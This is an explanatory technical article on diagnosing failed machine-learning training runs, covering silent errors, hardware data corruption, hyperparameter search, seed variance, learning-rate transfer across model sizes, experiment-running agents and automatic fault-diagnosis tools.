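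In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reproduced the fault in a small model. When they merged the copies, the loss on test data was 2.7% higher than it should have been after 2,000 steps and 4.7% higher after 4,000. Their system, TrainCheck, looks for such faults by checking rules that hold at every step of a correct run. One rule is that a call to the optimiser must change the weights.

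TrainCheck infers the rules from example programs that developers believe to be correct. It records their function calls and a short fingerprint of each tensor, and fills in templates such as "these two values always match" or "this call always happens inside that one". It then looks for a condition that separates the cases where a candidate rule holds from those where it fails. For example, "the weights on two processors match" failed 38 times for every time it held, because most layers are split. A method that kept only rules with few exceptions would have discarded this rule, but TrainCheck found that it always held for weights the program had marked as unsplit, and kept it with that condition. The rule catches the BLOOM fault one step after it takes effect.

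TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 reproduced real-world silent errors within one training step, while monitors of the loss, accuracy and gradient size together detected two. Its reports identified the exact cause in 10 of the 18 cases and came close in the other 8. On programs without known bugs, its false-alarm rate was below 2% when it had five or six similar examples to learn from. The checks usually slowed training by less than 2% on realistic workloads.

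An engineer still has to interpret the reports. In one investigation, TrainCheck listed 100 broken rules, of which 52 reflected the real problem, an optimiser that was updating the wrong set of weights. Many of the others reflected details specific to the example program, such as a particular dropout rate. The two errors TrainCheck missed were a miscounted number of steps, which ended training early, and a fault in the code that saves the model. Because it compares fingerprints of the numbers rather than the numbers, it is poorly suited to detecting the instability that a bad learning rate causes.

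### When the processor is wrong

When a processor miscalculates without reporting an error, engineers call it silent data corruption. Google estimated that this disrupted the training of its Gemini models every week or two, and Meta counted six incidents in a 54-day run.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) imitated such faults by flipping bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications while training small language models. The models used a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. Flipping the last digit bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In the experiments, only flips in the exponent measurably affected the final loss.

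Most of the damage came from faults in the backward pass, the part of each step that calculates the gradients. Gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient that exceeds a limit, prevented the worst damage but could also erase a step's whole gradient. Clipping multiplies the gradient by the limit divided by the gradient's size, so if a fault makes that size infinite, the multiplier is zero. In a distributed run, one faulty processor could cancel the work of thousands of others for that step, though the researchers tested only a single processor.

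One detector checks for sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates and repeats the training step when it finds one. The table gives the loss on test text after 10,000 steps.

| Weights in the model | No faults | Faults | Faults, with suspect steps repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

Each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps on average, and detection added about 1% to the running time. The researchers injected far more faults than occur in real systems, but never into a repeated step, which made recovery easier.

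Some corruption may cause no sudden jump in the loss. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted different parts of two small transformers and compared the largest change in the loss with the change remaining at the end. In a transformer, numbers called queries and keys determine how much each word's representation draws on the other words. Corrupting them in the forward pass, which calculates the model's outputs, barely changed the loss at the time but left the largest final differences of any forward-pass fault. The researchers therefore calculate the queries and keys twice and compare fingerprints of the results. Together with their other protections, this adds between 1.65% and 6.76% to the running time. They judged lasting damage against the variation between fault-free runs, whose final losses differed by less than 0.0005, so even a difference well outside that range can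 be small.

### Are these just ordinary software bugs?

Many training errors come from faulty code that a programmer can find and correct, as with Hugging Face's repeated seed, BLOOM's uneven clipping and Keras's wrong average. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues traced 88 silent training errors to their causes and found 32% in users' code, 32% in frameworks, 12% in mathematical operations, 12% in hardware and 8% in compilers, which translate programs into faster forms. They found that exact rules could detect errors as long as the rules applied to individual operations and not to the loss. They had expected to need rules based on probabilities, because training is random.

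Some of the 88 errors, such as unsuitable loss functions and dropout rates that were too high, are harder to describe as ordinary bugs because each line of code did what its author intended. The only evidence that these choices were wrong is that the model trains badly.

Even an ordinary fault in training usually has an unusual symptom. Nobody can work out in advance what loss a language model with 3 billion weights should reach after a trillion tokens, so a loss that is too high can go unnoticed. Weather models and other large simulations present a similar difficulty. Hugging Face, which had SmolLM2's scores for comparison, advises teams without such a record to ask the developers of a comparable open model for copies saved partway through training.

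## Why does fixing a model turn into a search?

Checks with known answers can show that the training code does what its author meant. If they all pass and the model still performs poorly, the hyperparameters are one possible cause, and developers usually test those by trial and error. Andrew Ng, in *Building Machine Learning Systems is More Debugging Than Development*, advises developers to build a simple system quickly, find its weaknesses and then improve it, because nobody knows at the start what the data will contain.

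### Why nobody can calculate the right settings

To compare settings, developers keep some labelled examples out of training, which they call the validation set. They are then looking for

h* = argmin over h of E_s[ L(train(h, s)) ]

Here h is a list of hyperparameters, s is the random seed, train(h, s) is the model that training produces, L is its loss on the validation set, and E_s is the average over seeds. The best settings, h*, are those with the lowest average validation loss. Trying one h with one seed takes a full training run.

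During training, the optimiser calculates the slope of the loss for every weight at once. Developers rarely have a slope to guide their choice of hyperparameters. A change in the learning rate alters every later step, and tracing its effect through the whole run usually takes too much computation.

Settings also interact. Weight decay, for example, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) explain in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* that weights trained with AdamW, a common optimiser, eventually settle at a steady overall size. Each update then changes them by a fraction proportional to √(ηd), where η is the learning rate and d is the weight decay. A learning rate of 0.001 with a weight decay of 0.1 therefore gives the same relative change as 0.002 with 0.05. A developer who finds the best learning rate and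 then changes the weight decay may have to search for the learning rate again.

The search is feasible because the loss changes predictably from one setting to the next near the best settings. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, Lourie, He and Cho (2025) trained 1,024 models with randomly chosen settings on each of three tasks, two with text and one with images. Near the optimum, the average score followed a smooth bowl shape, and the variation between seeds followed a normal distribution of constant width. This region covered between a third and a half of the settings they searched. A developer therefore doesn't need to find the exact best values, but still has to train models to find the bowl.

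### Four ways to search

Grid search tries every combination of a few chosen values for each setting. Five values for each of six settings require 5⁶, or 15,625, training runs. At an hour each on one machine, they would take about 21 months, and a seventh setting with five values would multiply that time by five.

A grid also uses most of its runs to vary settings that may not matter. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, a 2026 text, notes that 60 runs spread over six settings let a grid try only about two values of each. Random search, which draws every setting at random for each run, tries 60 values of each. If only the learning rate affects the result, the grid has tested two learning rates about 30 times each. *Hyperparameter Optimization*, a 2021 review of the field, notes that often only a few settings have much influence, and that adding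 runs to a random search later is easy, while refining a grid is awkward.

If good settings fill a fraction v of the space, the chance that at least one of K random draws lands among them is

1 − (1 − v)^K

For v = 5%, 59 draws give a 95% chance of at least one good result. The number of settings doesn't appear in the formula, but it can affect v. If a good result requires each of six settings to be in the right half of its range, v is 1/64 and the developer needs 191 draws for the same chance. With ten such settings, the developer needs 3,067. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) uses this calculation to explain why random search does well when few settings matter and badly when many do.

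Unlike those two methods, Bayesian optimisation uses earlier results to choose the next run. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop. The program fits a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the score for any settings and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. An acquisition function uses the predicted score and its uncertainty to rate how useful a run with those settings would be. The program trains a model with the highest-rated settings, adds the result to its data and fits the surrogate again.

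One simple acquisition function subtracts the uncertainty from the predicted loss, and the program tries the setting with the lowest result. If the surrogate predicts a loss of 2.30 ± 0.02 for one setting and 2.35 ± 0.10 for another, the results are 2.28 and 2.25. The program tries the second setting, even though its predicted loss is higher, because it could turn out to be much better.

The fourth method, successive halving, saves time by stopping poor runs early. The developer starts many short runs, keeps the best fraction and trains those further. Despite the name, the fraction need not be a half. This example starts with 81 settings and keeps a third each time.

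| Round | Settings left | Passes over the data for each | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The search uses 405 passes, compared with 6,561 for training all 81 settings to the end. But a setting with a low learning rate may look bad after one pass and be the best after 81, and this search would drop it in the first round. *An Asymptotically Optimal Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm and Hyperparameter Optimization* (2020) explains that trying more settings leaves less training for each before the first cut, while trying fewer means spending more time on bad ones. *Hyperband* (2016) deals with this trade-off by running successive halving several times, with different numbers of starting settings.

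### The best run is partly lucky

A developer who searches over settings can see an improvement where there is none. Suppose 20 settings all have an average accuracy of 80%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points between seeds, and the developer trains once with each and picks the highest score. The largest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest score will be about 80.9%. If the developer trains again with the same setting and a new seed, the expected score is 80%.

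The bias grows slowly with the number of runs. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the multiplier as 1.03 for 4 candidates and 1.77 for 16.

A run can be lucky in two ways. Its seed may have led to better weights than the setting usually produces, so the model is better but the setting isn't. Or the model may happen to suit the particular examples in the validation set, so even the model is no better. The developer has to repeat the training with several new seeds to find out whether the setting is good, and checking the model itself requires a fresh test set that played no part in the choice.

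To measure what happens without fresh examples, Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, keeping a new version whenever it scored higher on a fixed set of questions. No training took place, but the selection works the same way. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on held-out questions when the fixed set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, although a single estimate of the gain was still typically off by about 6 points.

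The error can also be much smaller. In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) audited Orcetra, their own program for choosing and tuning models automatically. Orcetra had seemed to beat two established tools, but it had scored every candidate on the test set and reported the best result. It had also often exceeded its 60-second limit, taking a median of 120 seconds. They corrected both faults and gave all three tools an equal share of the machine's computing resources. On the datasets they ran again, Orcetra's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%.

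Choosing a candidate by its test-set score accounted for only 4.8 points of that fall, and unequal computing time accounted for most of the rest. Direct measurement showed that this choice inflated accuracy by at most 0.27 points, about a fifth of what a formula based on each candidate's separate error predicted. All the candidates were tested on the same examples, so an unusually easy test set raised every score and gave no candidate an advantage. Luck with the seed doesn't cancel in this way when the random choices differ between runs.

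### How much the seed can matter

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe spending several weeks on what turned out to be noise. They were fine-tuning language models (training existing models further) to reason in Greek. When accuracy didn't improve, they blamed the training data and built five more datasets, but none helped. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed.

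| Seed | Average score | Score on logic questions | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The range of 7.7 points was larger than every effect of data or training method they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written. Some of the range may reflect formatting more than reasoning, since the worst run often left out the line that the scoring program looked for. Despite their different seeds, all three models reasoned in Greek and at about the same length.

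To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

seeds for each version, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. Here σ was 4.4 points, so the largest effect of interest, 6.3 points, called for 11 seeds per version, and an effect of 3.2 points called for 40. The researchers could afford neither. Even σ is uncertain, because three runs are consistent with anything from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

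A statistical test on results from a single seed can give false confidence. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a competition entry that seemed to improve steadily as its training set grew to 2,600 examples, and one of the gains passed a significance test. With three new seeds, the average scores were flat and the best training-set size differed between seeds. The test had accounted for the choice of test examples but not for randomness in training.

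Controlling one source of randomness can leave most of the variation between training runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the loss of a language model with 300 million weights, using five runs for each comparison. The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) used eight seeds and found that the benchmark accuracy of models with 1.3 billion weights varied greatly, and still varied substantially when the data order was fixed.

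### A setting that works is not a diagnosis

Debugging means finding the cause of a bad result. Tuning is a search for settings that give a good one, so it can succeed while leaving a coding fault in place. For example, a program might add up the losses in a batch of 32 examples when it should average them. With plain gradient descent, every update is 32 times too large. If the right learning rate is 0.1, a search will settle on about 0.003, and training will look normal. The problem reappears when someone doubles the batch size, because every update doubles too. Checking the loss before training would have exposed the mistake without any search.

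The same failure may also have several possible fixes. In *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2025) searched for alternative repairs to faulty neural networks with known repairs, and found some that worked just as well and sometimes better. So even if lowering the learning rate fixes a failure, the old rate was not necessarily the fault. Random search also often outperformed a tool designed to repair such networks, so a developer can fix a model without diagnosing the fault.

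A search program may not distinguish a bad setting from a crash. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) recorded a loss of 100 for any run that exhausted the processor's memory, while a normal run scored about 1. This steers the search away from models too big to fit. But if a coding fault used up the memory, the search would avoid the settings that triggered the fault and never report it.

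Controlled experiments can supply the missing explanation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that their model scored 17.5 points lower on Greek questions than on English ones, which suggested that it reasoned worse in Greek. They then kept the questions and the answer language the same and varied only the reasoning language. The difference shrank to 1.4 points, well within the noise. The English test had contained easier questions. No retraining was necessary, and the result ruled out a possible cause, which a higher score from a new setting could not have done.

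*Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an AI agent that tunes programs for aerospace control. The framework first measures how much the baseline's results vary between random seeds, and counts a change as an improvement only if the gain clearly exceeds that variation on new seeds. It then runs an ablation, returning each changed setting to its default in turn while keeping the others fixed, to see which ones mattered.

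An ablation can still give misleading results when changes interact. If a developer doubles the learning rate and halves the weight decay, the relative size of AdamW's later updates stays the same. Undoing either change alone would alter it, so both changes could look essential even if undoing them together did no harm. This framework protects against that mistake by first requiring the full set of changes to beat the baseline.

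### Predicting a large run from small ones

Developers can't run dozens of trials of a model that takes months to train, so they tune small models and try to predict good settings for the large one. If such predictions were reliable, much of the work would be less like a search and more like ordinary engineering.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested this with language models of 4 million to 268 million weights. They tried to recover a scaling law, a formula that predicts how the loss falls as the model and its training data grow. They could see no law after trying 4 settings at each size, and 16 were still too few. A rough law appeared with 64 settings and an accurate one with 256. Small models were harder to tune. At 4 million weights, only 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.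 By the formula for random search, a 95% chance of finding such a setting takes 37 draws at the smaller size and 10 at the larger.

The smallest models train in under an hour on one processor, so hundreds of runs are practical. The researchers used the approach to study where in a transformer to put the normalisation layers, which keep internal values within a steady range. The field had taken years to settle this question, and they found that placing the layers before the main calculations works better as models grow. Developers looking for silent errors can also use a scaling law to estimate the loss a large run should reach, an estimate they otherwise lack. It is rough, because small mistakes in the fit grow when developers extend it to much larger models.

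For the learning rate, the best-known method is maximal update parametrisation, or μP. In a standard network, the best learning rate changes with width, the number of values each layer calculates. μP rescales the learning rates so that the best base value should stay the same. With the Adam optimiser, μP divides the hidden layers' learning rate by m when the network is m times as wide. If 0.01 works at a width of 128, the hidden layers of a network of width 1,024 would use 0.01 / 8, or 0.00125. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) proves that under μP the best base value settles to a constant above zero as width grows.

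In practice, the method seems to work for a different reason than its theory gives. Kosson and colleagues found that μP's assumptions about how updates line up with a layer's inputs hold only briefly at the start of training language models. After that, weight decay keeps the relative changes similar across widths, as long as the developer multiplies the weight decay by m when dividing the learning rate by m. Standard weight decay isn't scaled this way, so the learning rate transfers poorly in longer runs.

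*Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) reports that μP transferred well to wider image models but not to a substantially deeper one, which learned too little even from its training data. In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026), the best learning rate varied by a factor of 2 across four model sizes with μP and by a factor of 5 without it. That stability makes tuning easier, but the default setup still reached a lower loss at every size.

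The main alternative is to fit a formula to the best learning rates from smaller runs. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) found that the best learning rate was proportional to T^(−0.32), where T is the number of training tokens, so doubling the data lowers it by about 20%. Predicting the best rate for each data size from the other sizes gave an average error of 1.5%. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared a fitted formula with an extended version of μP on models of 4 billion and 12 billion weights, each trained on 500 billion tokens. The formula gave better results at both sizes, even though the 4-billion model differed from the small model only in width.

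These formulas can also fail. In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the best learning rate for larger runs was higher than predicted by a straight line through the smaller runs on logarithmic axes. The line fitted better when they used the effective learning rate, which measures how far each step turns the direction of the weights, regardless of their overall size. The table shows the computing lost to the errors for a model with 707 million weights and 100 billion tokens. The predictions came from runs of the same model on less data, and all amounts of computing are percentages of that used for one full run.

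| Spent on the smaller runs | Extra training needed, ordinary learning rate | Extra training needed, effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 17.0% | 1.2% |
| 21% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

Extra training here means the additional computing needed to make up for not using the best learning rate. With enough smaller runs, both methods come close to that rate, and even a fairly poor prediction requires much less additional computing than repeating the full run several times.

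A formula may not hold under different conditions. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) found that existing rules for transferring settings did poorly when training passed over the same data several times. New formulas that included the number of passes did well on larger runs, but fitting them still required a grid search on smaller models.

### Agents that run the experiments

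AI agents now carry out many of these experiments. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes agents that ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam video, using 16 processors for 27 days, or about an hour of processor time per experiment. Selection bias is harder to ignore with so many experiments. If all 10,469 runs were equally good and their scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the best score would be about 3.9 standard deviations above the true average.

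Ferreira and colleagues compared agents to older search methods on one task, tuning a language model with about 50 million weights. Each method had 24 hours of training time, split into five-minute runs, and the researchers repeated every search with three seeds. Most methods could change only 14 settings, but one type of agent could edit the training code. Scores are in bits per byte, where lower is better.

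| Method | Average best score |
|---|---|
| Starting settings | 0.991 |
| Agent limited to the 14 settings (Qwen3.5-27B) | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 0.9873 |
| Agent editing the code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a form of Bayesian optimisation | 0.9768 |
| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 |

CMA-ES, a classical method that keeps an estimate of where good settings lie, scored 0.9785 on its own. In the combined version, the language model saw this estimate on 30% of the runs and could replace the suggested settings. TPE and the code-editing agent effectively tied, since the gap between them is far smaller than the variation between seeds. Two other methods that used a language model to choose settings ran out of memory in 48% and 61% of their runs, about as often as random search, although the model could see the earlier failures. TPE ran out of memory in 11% of its runs.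 The language models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

Brunzema and colleagues also combine the two approaches, with an agent that can inspect the surrogate's predictions and accept or overrule them. The agent matched standard Bayesian optimisation when it had no prior knowledge of the problem and did better when it had written advice. Using more agents can also help. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) report that a team of agents reached a target loss 1.9 times as fast as a single agent.

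Gains become harder to find as a search goes on. *Rehearse* (2026) analysed the logs of one agent system and found that 70% of the changes the system made in the first two rounds helped, compared with 43% from the sixth round onwards. Among the changes that helped, the average gain fell from 3.6% to 0.3%. A gain that small can easily be within the variation between random seeds, so late gains take more repeated runs to confirm than early ones.

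In *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle*, Ray, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent system that LinkedIn has tried on models it uses in its business. The system usually runs four experiments at a time and compares them all with the same current best model. When a run fails, the agent reads the error logs to check whether the training environment caused the failure, and engineers review any fix it proposes to the experiment software. After the search, the system compares the chosen model with the original on data not used to choose it. By this test, the system improved 28 of 100 models.

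In 49 trials on a model that recommends connections between people, the agent found a version with 9.3% higher recall, the share of relevant people who appear in the model's top 1,000 suggestions. This version had a wider but shallower network, used more of each person's connections, averaged four predictions and had different training settings. The result doesn't show which changes raised recall or what had limited the original model.

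## How well do automatic tools diagnose a failed training run?

A search for better settings can produce a good model without explaining what was wrong with the old one. Researchers have built tools that examine a failed training run and try to name the likely fault. Similar tools for ordinary software have existed for decades, and they start from the program's tests.

### Comparing tests that pass and fail

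Spectrum-based fault localisation records which lines of a program run in each test. As *FDG* (2021) explains, a line is more suspicious if it tends to run in failing tests and not in passing ones. The widely used Ochiai formula turns this into a score between 0 and 1:

score = e_f / √((e_f + n_f) × (e_f + e_p))

Here e_f is the number of failing tests that run the line, n_f is the number of failing tests that don't, and e_p is the number of passing tests that run it.

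Suppose a programmer tests the clinic's rule-based spam filter on four messages before adding the exception for known senders. The filter wrongly blocks the clinic's message and handles the other three correctly.

| Line | Clinic's message (fails) | Spam in capitals | Spam with "free" and "click" | Friend's letter | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message | runs | runs | runs | runs | 0.50 |
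| Block for capitals | | runs | | | 0 |
| Block for "free" and "click" | runs | | runs | | 0.71 |
| Deliver | | | | runs | 0 |

The faulty rule gets the highest score, 1/√(1 × 2), or 0.71.

The method has limits even in ordinary software. It needs a failing test that triggers the fault, and *SBEST* (2024) found such tests for only 3.33% of the crash-report bugs it studied. Lines that always run together get the same score. In a four-test example in *Learning Likely Invariants to Explain Why a Program Fails* (2016), nine lines had only two different scores among them.

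The logistic regression filter runs the same few lines for every message, so with one failing test and three passing ones, every line gets the same score, 0.50. A neural network has the same problem, because nearly every input goes through the same operations and only the numbers differ.

Cao, Wen and colleagues (2022) argue in *DeepFD* that the method also transfers badly because no model gets every prediction right, so a wrong prediction doesn't show that the training program has a fault. Some researchers score a trained network's neurons instead of lines of code. Cao and colleagues object that adjusting the suspicious neurons can hide the fault that produced them, such as an unsuitable loss function.

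### Rules for spotting symptoms

Most tools for diagnosing training runs track how the numbers inside the network change during the run. *DeepLocalize* (Wardat, Le and Rajan, 2021) was the first of these tools to try to locate the fault. After each batch of data, it checks the loss, the accuracy, and each layer's outputs, weights and updates. It reports a problem if a value becomes infinite or undefined, if a layer's average is zero too often, or if an average stays the same for 50 steps. The report names the layer and the stage of the calculation where it found the problem.

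DeepLocalize detected a problem in 34 of 40 faulty programs from the programming sites Stack Overflow and GitHub, and located the fault in 21. Three checks built into Keras together detected a problem in 32 but located none of the faults. All 40 programs were faulty, so these figures don't measure false alarms.

DeepLocalize often missed a fault's location because the first visible symptom can appear somewhere else. In one program, the developer had set the learning rate to 0.1 instead of 0.001, and the tool reported an error in the second layer. The learning rate affects every layer, so a developer who inspected only the second would have found nothing wrong.

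*DeepDiagnosis* (Wardat, Dantas Cruz and colleagues, 2022) added suggested repairs. It looks for eight symptoms, including vanishing gradients. A gradient can shrink as it passes back through the layers, until training stalls (*TFCheck*, 2019). The sigmoid, an S-shaped function that many older networks apply after each layer, has a slope of at most 0.25. If the weights don't change the gradient's size, twelve such layers shrink it to at most 0.25¹², or about 0.00000006, of its original size. DeepDiagnosis reports a vanishing gradient when the average gradient falls below 0.0000001.

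DeepDiagnosis then uses a decision tree with 24 rules to choose one of seven suggestions, such as changing the learning rate or the loss function, based on the symptom and its location. Of 53 faulty programs, it detected 46, located the fault in 34 and suggested a correct fix for 28.

AutoTrainer also tries the repairs. *Repairing DNN Architecture* (2023) explains that AutoTrainer checks for five symptoms and works through a list of built-in remedies until the symptom disappears. For each remedy, it continues training the existing model instead of starting over, which saves time but keeps any damage the fault has done to the weights. On the same 53 programs, AutoTrainer detected faults in 24 and repaired 16.

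A rule can also point to the wrong cause. One common check compares the gradient from the data with the gradient from regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small, and warns if the penalty's gradient dominates. In *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022), this check repeatedly pointed to regularisation when the problem was vanishing gradients. The data's gradient had fallen to exactly zero, so any penalty would have triggered the warning.

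### Checking the program without running it

Nikanjam, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2021) introduced Neuralint in *Automatic Fault Detection for Deep Learning Programs Using Graph Transformations*. The tool checks a deep learning program for faults without a training run. It represents the program as a graph of layers, loss function, optimiser and data, and searches the graph for patterns that break any of 23 rules.

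One example is a program that learns to tell apples from oranges and has low accuracy. Its last step, softmax, produces two probabilities that add up to 1, but its loss function treats each output as a separate yes-or-no question. The tool Neuralint reports this mismatch, along with two poor choices in the size and number of the image filters. The mismatch would change the loss if there were three or more classes, but this program has only two. If the network gives the right class a probability of p, it gives the other 1 − p, and both the program's loss and the recommended one equal −ln p, so correcting the mismatch would not have raised the accuracy.

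Nikanjam and colleagues tested their own tool, Neuralint, and found that it caught 70.5% of the real faults (recall) and that every fault it reported was real (100% precision). They counted inefficient designs as well as faults, so the high precision doesn't mean that acting on every report would improve the model.

### Learning from injected faults

Rules need thresholds, and a threshold that suits one network may be wrong for another. Cao and colleagues therefore trained classifiers to recognise faults. They took 233 working programs and injected up to five types of fault into each: an unsuitable loss function, optimiser or activation function (the function, such as a sigmoid, applied to a layer's weighted sum), too little training, and a bad learning rate. Because training is random, they ran each program 20 times and counted an altered version as faulty only if its accuracy was significantly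 lower than the original's. This produced 4,460 altered programs.

The tool DeepFD records 20 measurements during training, such as the loss and the average weight. It summarises each with eight statistics, giving 160 features. Three standard classifiers predict the fault types from these features, and DeepFD reports every type that any of them predicts. It then finds the lines of code that set the corresponding options.

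On injected faults, the classifiers' accuracy averaged between 70% and 78% across six datasets. On 52 real programs, DeepFD diagnosed 27 correctly and located the fault in 22. The best competing tool, UMLAUT, which combines rules about the program with rules about the training run, diagnosed 14 correctly and located the fault in 12. A diagnosis counted as correct if it included at least one real fault, which favours tools that name several faults.

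### A comparison on the same faults

Kim and colleagues also compared these tools on a common benchmark. They injected 25 faults into six models for tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, sorting news stories and steering a simulated car. For real faults, they used 9 of the 58 programs that Cao and colleagues had collected, after dropping those whose failure they couldn't reproduce or whose supposed fix made no significant difference.

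The localisation test used 13 of the injected faults and all 9 real programs, which had up to five faults each. The researchers first counted an answer as correct only if it matched the known fix. They then also accepted other fixes that worked at least as well.

| Tool | Recall, known fix only | Precision, known fix only | Recall, any valid fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
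| Neuralint | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

Kim and colleagues looked for the other fixes by changing one hyperparameter at a time, training each new version ten times and continuing from the versions that did no worse. Within 48 hours per fault, they found an average of 69 valid alternatives for each injected fault and 28 for each real one.

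A failed training run can have several correct fixes, because changing one setting can make up for another. Suppose each training step removes a fraction η of a model's remaining error, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.01, 37% of the error remains after 100 steps. Raising η to 0.1 leaves 0.003% after the same 100 steps, and keeping η at 0.01 but training for 1,000 steps leaves 0.004%. If one tool reported the learning rate as the fault and another reported the length of training, both would be right.

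Accepting more answers also makes the test easier. Kim and colleagues compared each tool's answer with the most similar valid fix, and one fault had 291 alternatives. Even a tool that guessed would probably have scored higher under this rule, so DeepFD's rise from 0.31 to 0.61 is partly due to the scoring.

A similar explanation partly accounts for GPT-4's recall. It read each program and listed 6.5 possible problems on average, and a researcher matched them by hand to the benchmark's fault types. An engineer would have to check several suggestions to find the right one. GPT-4 named every injected fault but only 62% of the real ones when only the known fix counted. The real programs came from Stack Overflow, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training. It couldn't have seen the injected faults, though several of the models it examined were built for standard teaching datasets.

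### Repair without diagnosis

Kim and colleagues measured repairs by how much of the lost performance they recovered:

improvement = (repaired − faulty) / (known fix − faulty)

For example, an injected fault in the activation function lowered the news classifier's accuracy to 39%, and the known fix raised it to 82%. Random search raised it to 67% on average, gaining 28 of the 43 percentage points that the known fix gained, for an improvement of 0.65. AutoTrainer's repair lowered accuracy from 39% to 23%.

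With 20 times the original training time, the median improvement across the benchmark was 0.55 for random search and 0.18 for AutoTrainer. Two more advanced search methods scored 0.55 and 0.45. AutoTrainer can change fewer settings than the search methods, but it did well when the fault matched one of its remedies. It raised one digit classifier's accuracy from 11% to 99%, while random search averaged 43%. The search methods' successful repairs typically changed 80% to 90% of the hyperparameters, so a developer could not use them to tell what had been wrong.

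GPT-4's repairs had a median improvement of 1.0, matching the known fixes. GPT-4 was prompted for settings suited to the task and wasn't told what the fault was. For all seven faults injected into the news classifier, its settings gave an average accuracy of 81%, which suggests that it was recommending settings that generally work for such a task. It failed on a real program whose faults included badly prepared data. Accuracy stayed at 10%, compared with 99% for the known fix, because the repair could change only the model and its training settings.

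GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models are much better at programming, so these results probably understate what language models can do now. GPT-4 also worked only from the code, whereas an agent can run the program, look at the loss and test its own diagnosis.

### Recognising the program instead of the fault

A classifier like DeepFD's is most useful if it works on programs it has never seen. Jahan (2026) tested this in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, using 5,542 records of training runs produced by injecting faults into 38 real programs. In one test, Jahan divided the runs at random, so runs of the same program could appear in both the training and test data. In the other, Jahan kept all the runs of each program together, so the test data contained only programs that were not in the training data.

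The main classifier used logistic regression on measurements from the first five epochs, or passes over the data. It classified each fault as a problem with the layers, the hyperparameters, the loss function or the optimiser. Jahan scored it by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each fault type, so guessing gives 0.25 even if one type is much more common.

The classifier scored 0.469 on familiar programs and 0.279 on unfamiliar ones. The 95% confidence interval for the lower score, 0.232 to 0.319, included the score expected by chance. More powerful classifiers using the features from DeepFD and a later tool, DEFault, scored above 0.65 on familiar programs and 0.32 on unfamiliar ones.

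Jahan's further experiments show that the classifiers partly learn to recognise the program. Using the same measurements, a classifier could identify which program a run came from with 62% accuracy, compared with 2.6% by chance among the 38 programs. Recognising the program helps predict the fault because the programs had different mixes of faults. For example, when Jahan added two rarer fault types to the task, all the activation faults came from two programs and all the regularisation faults from one.

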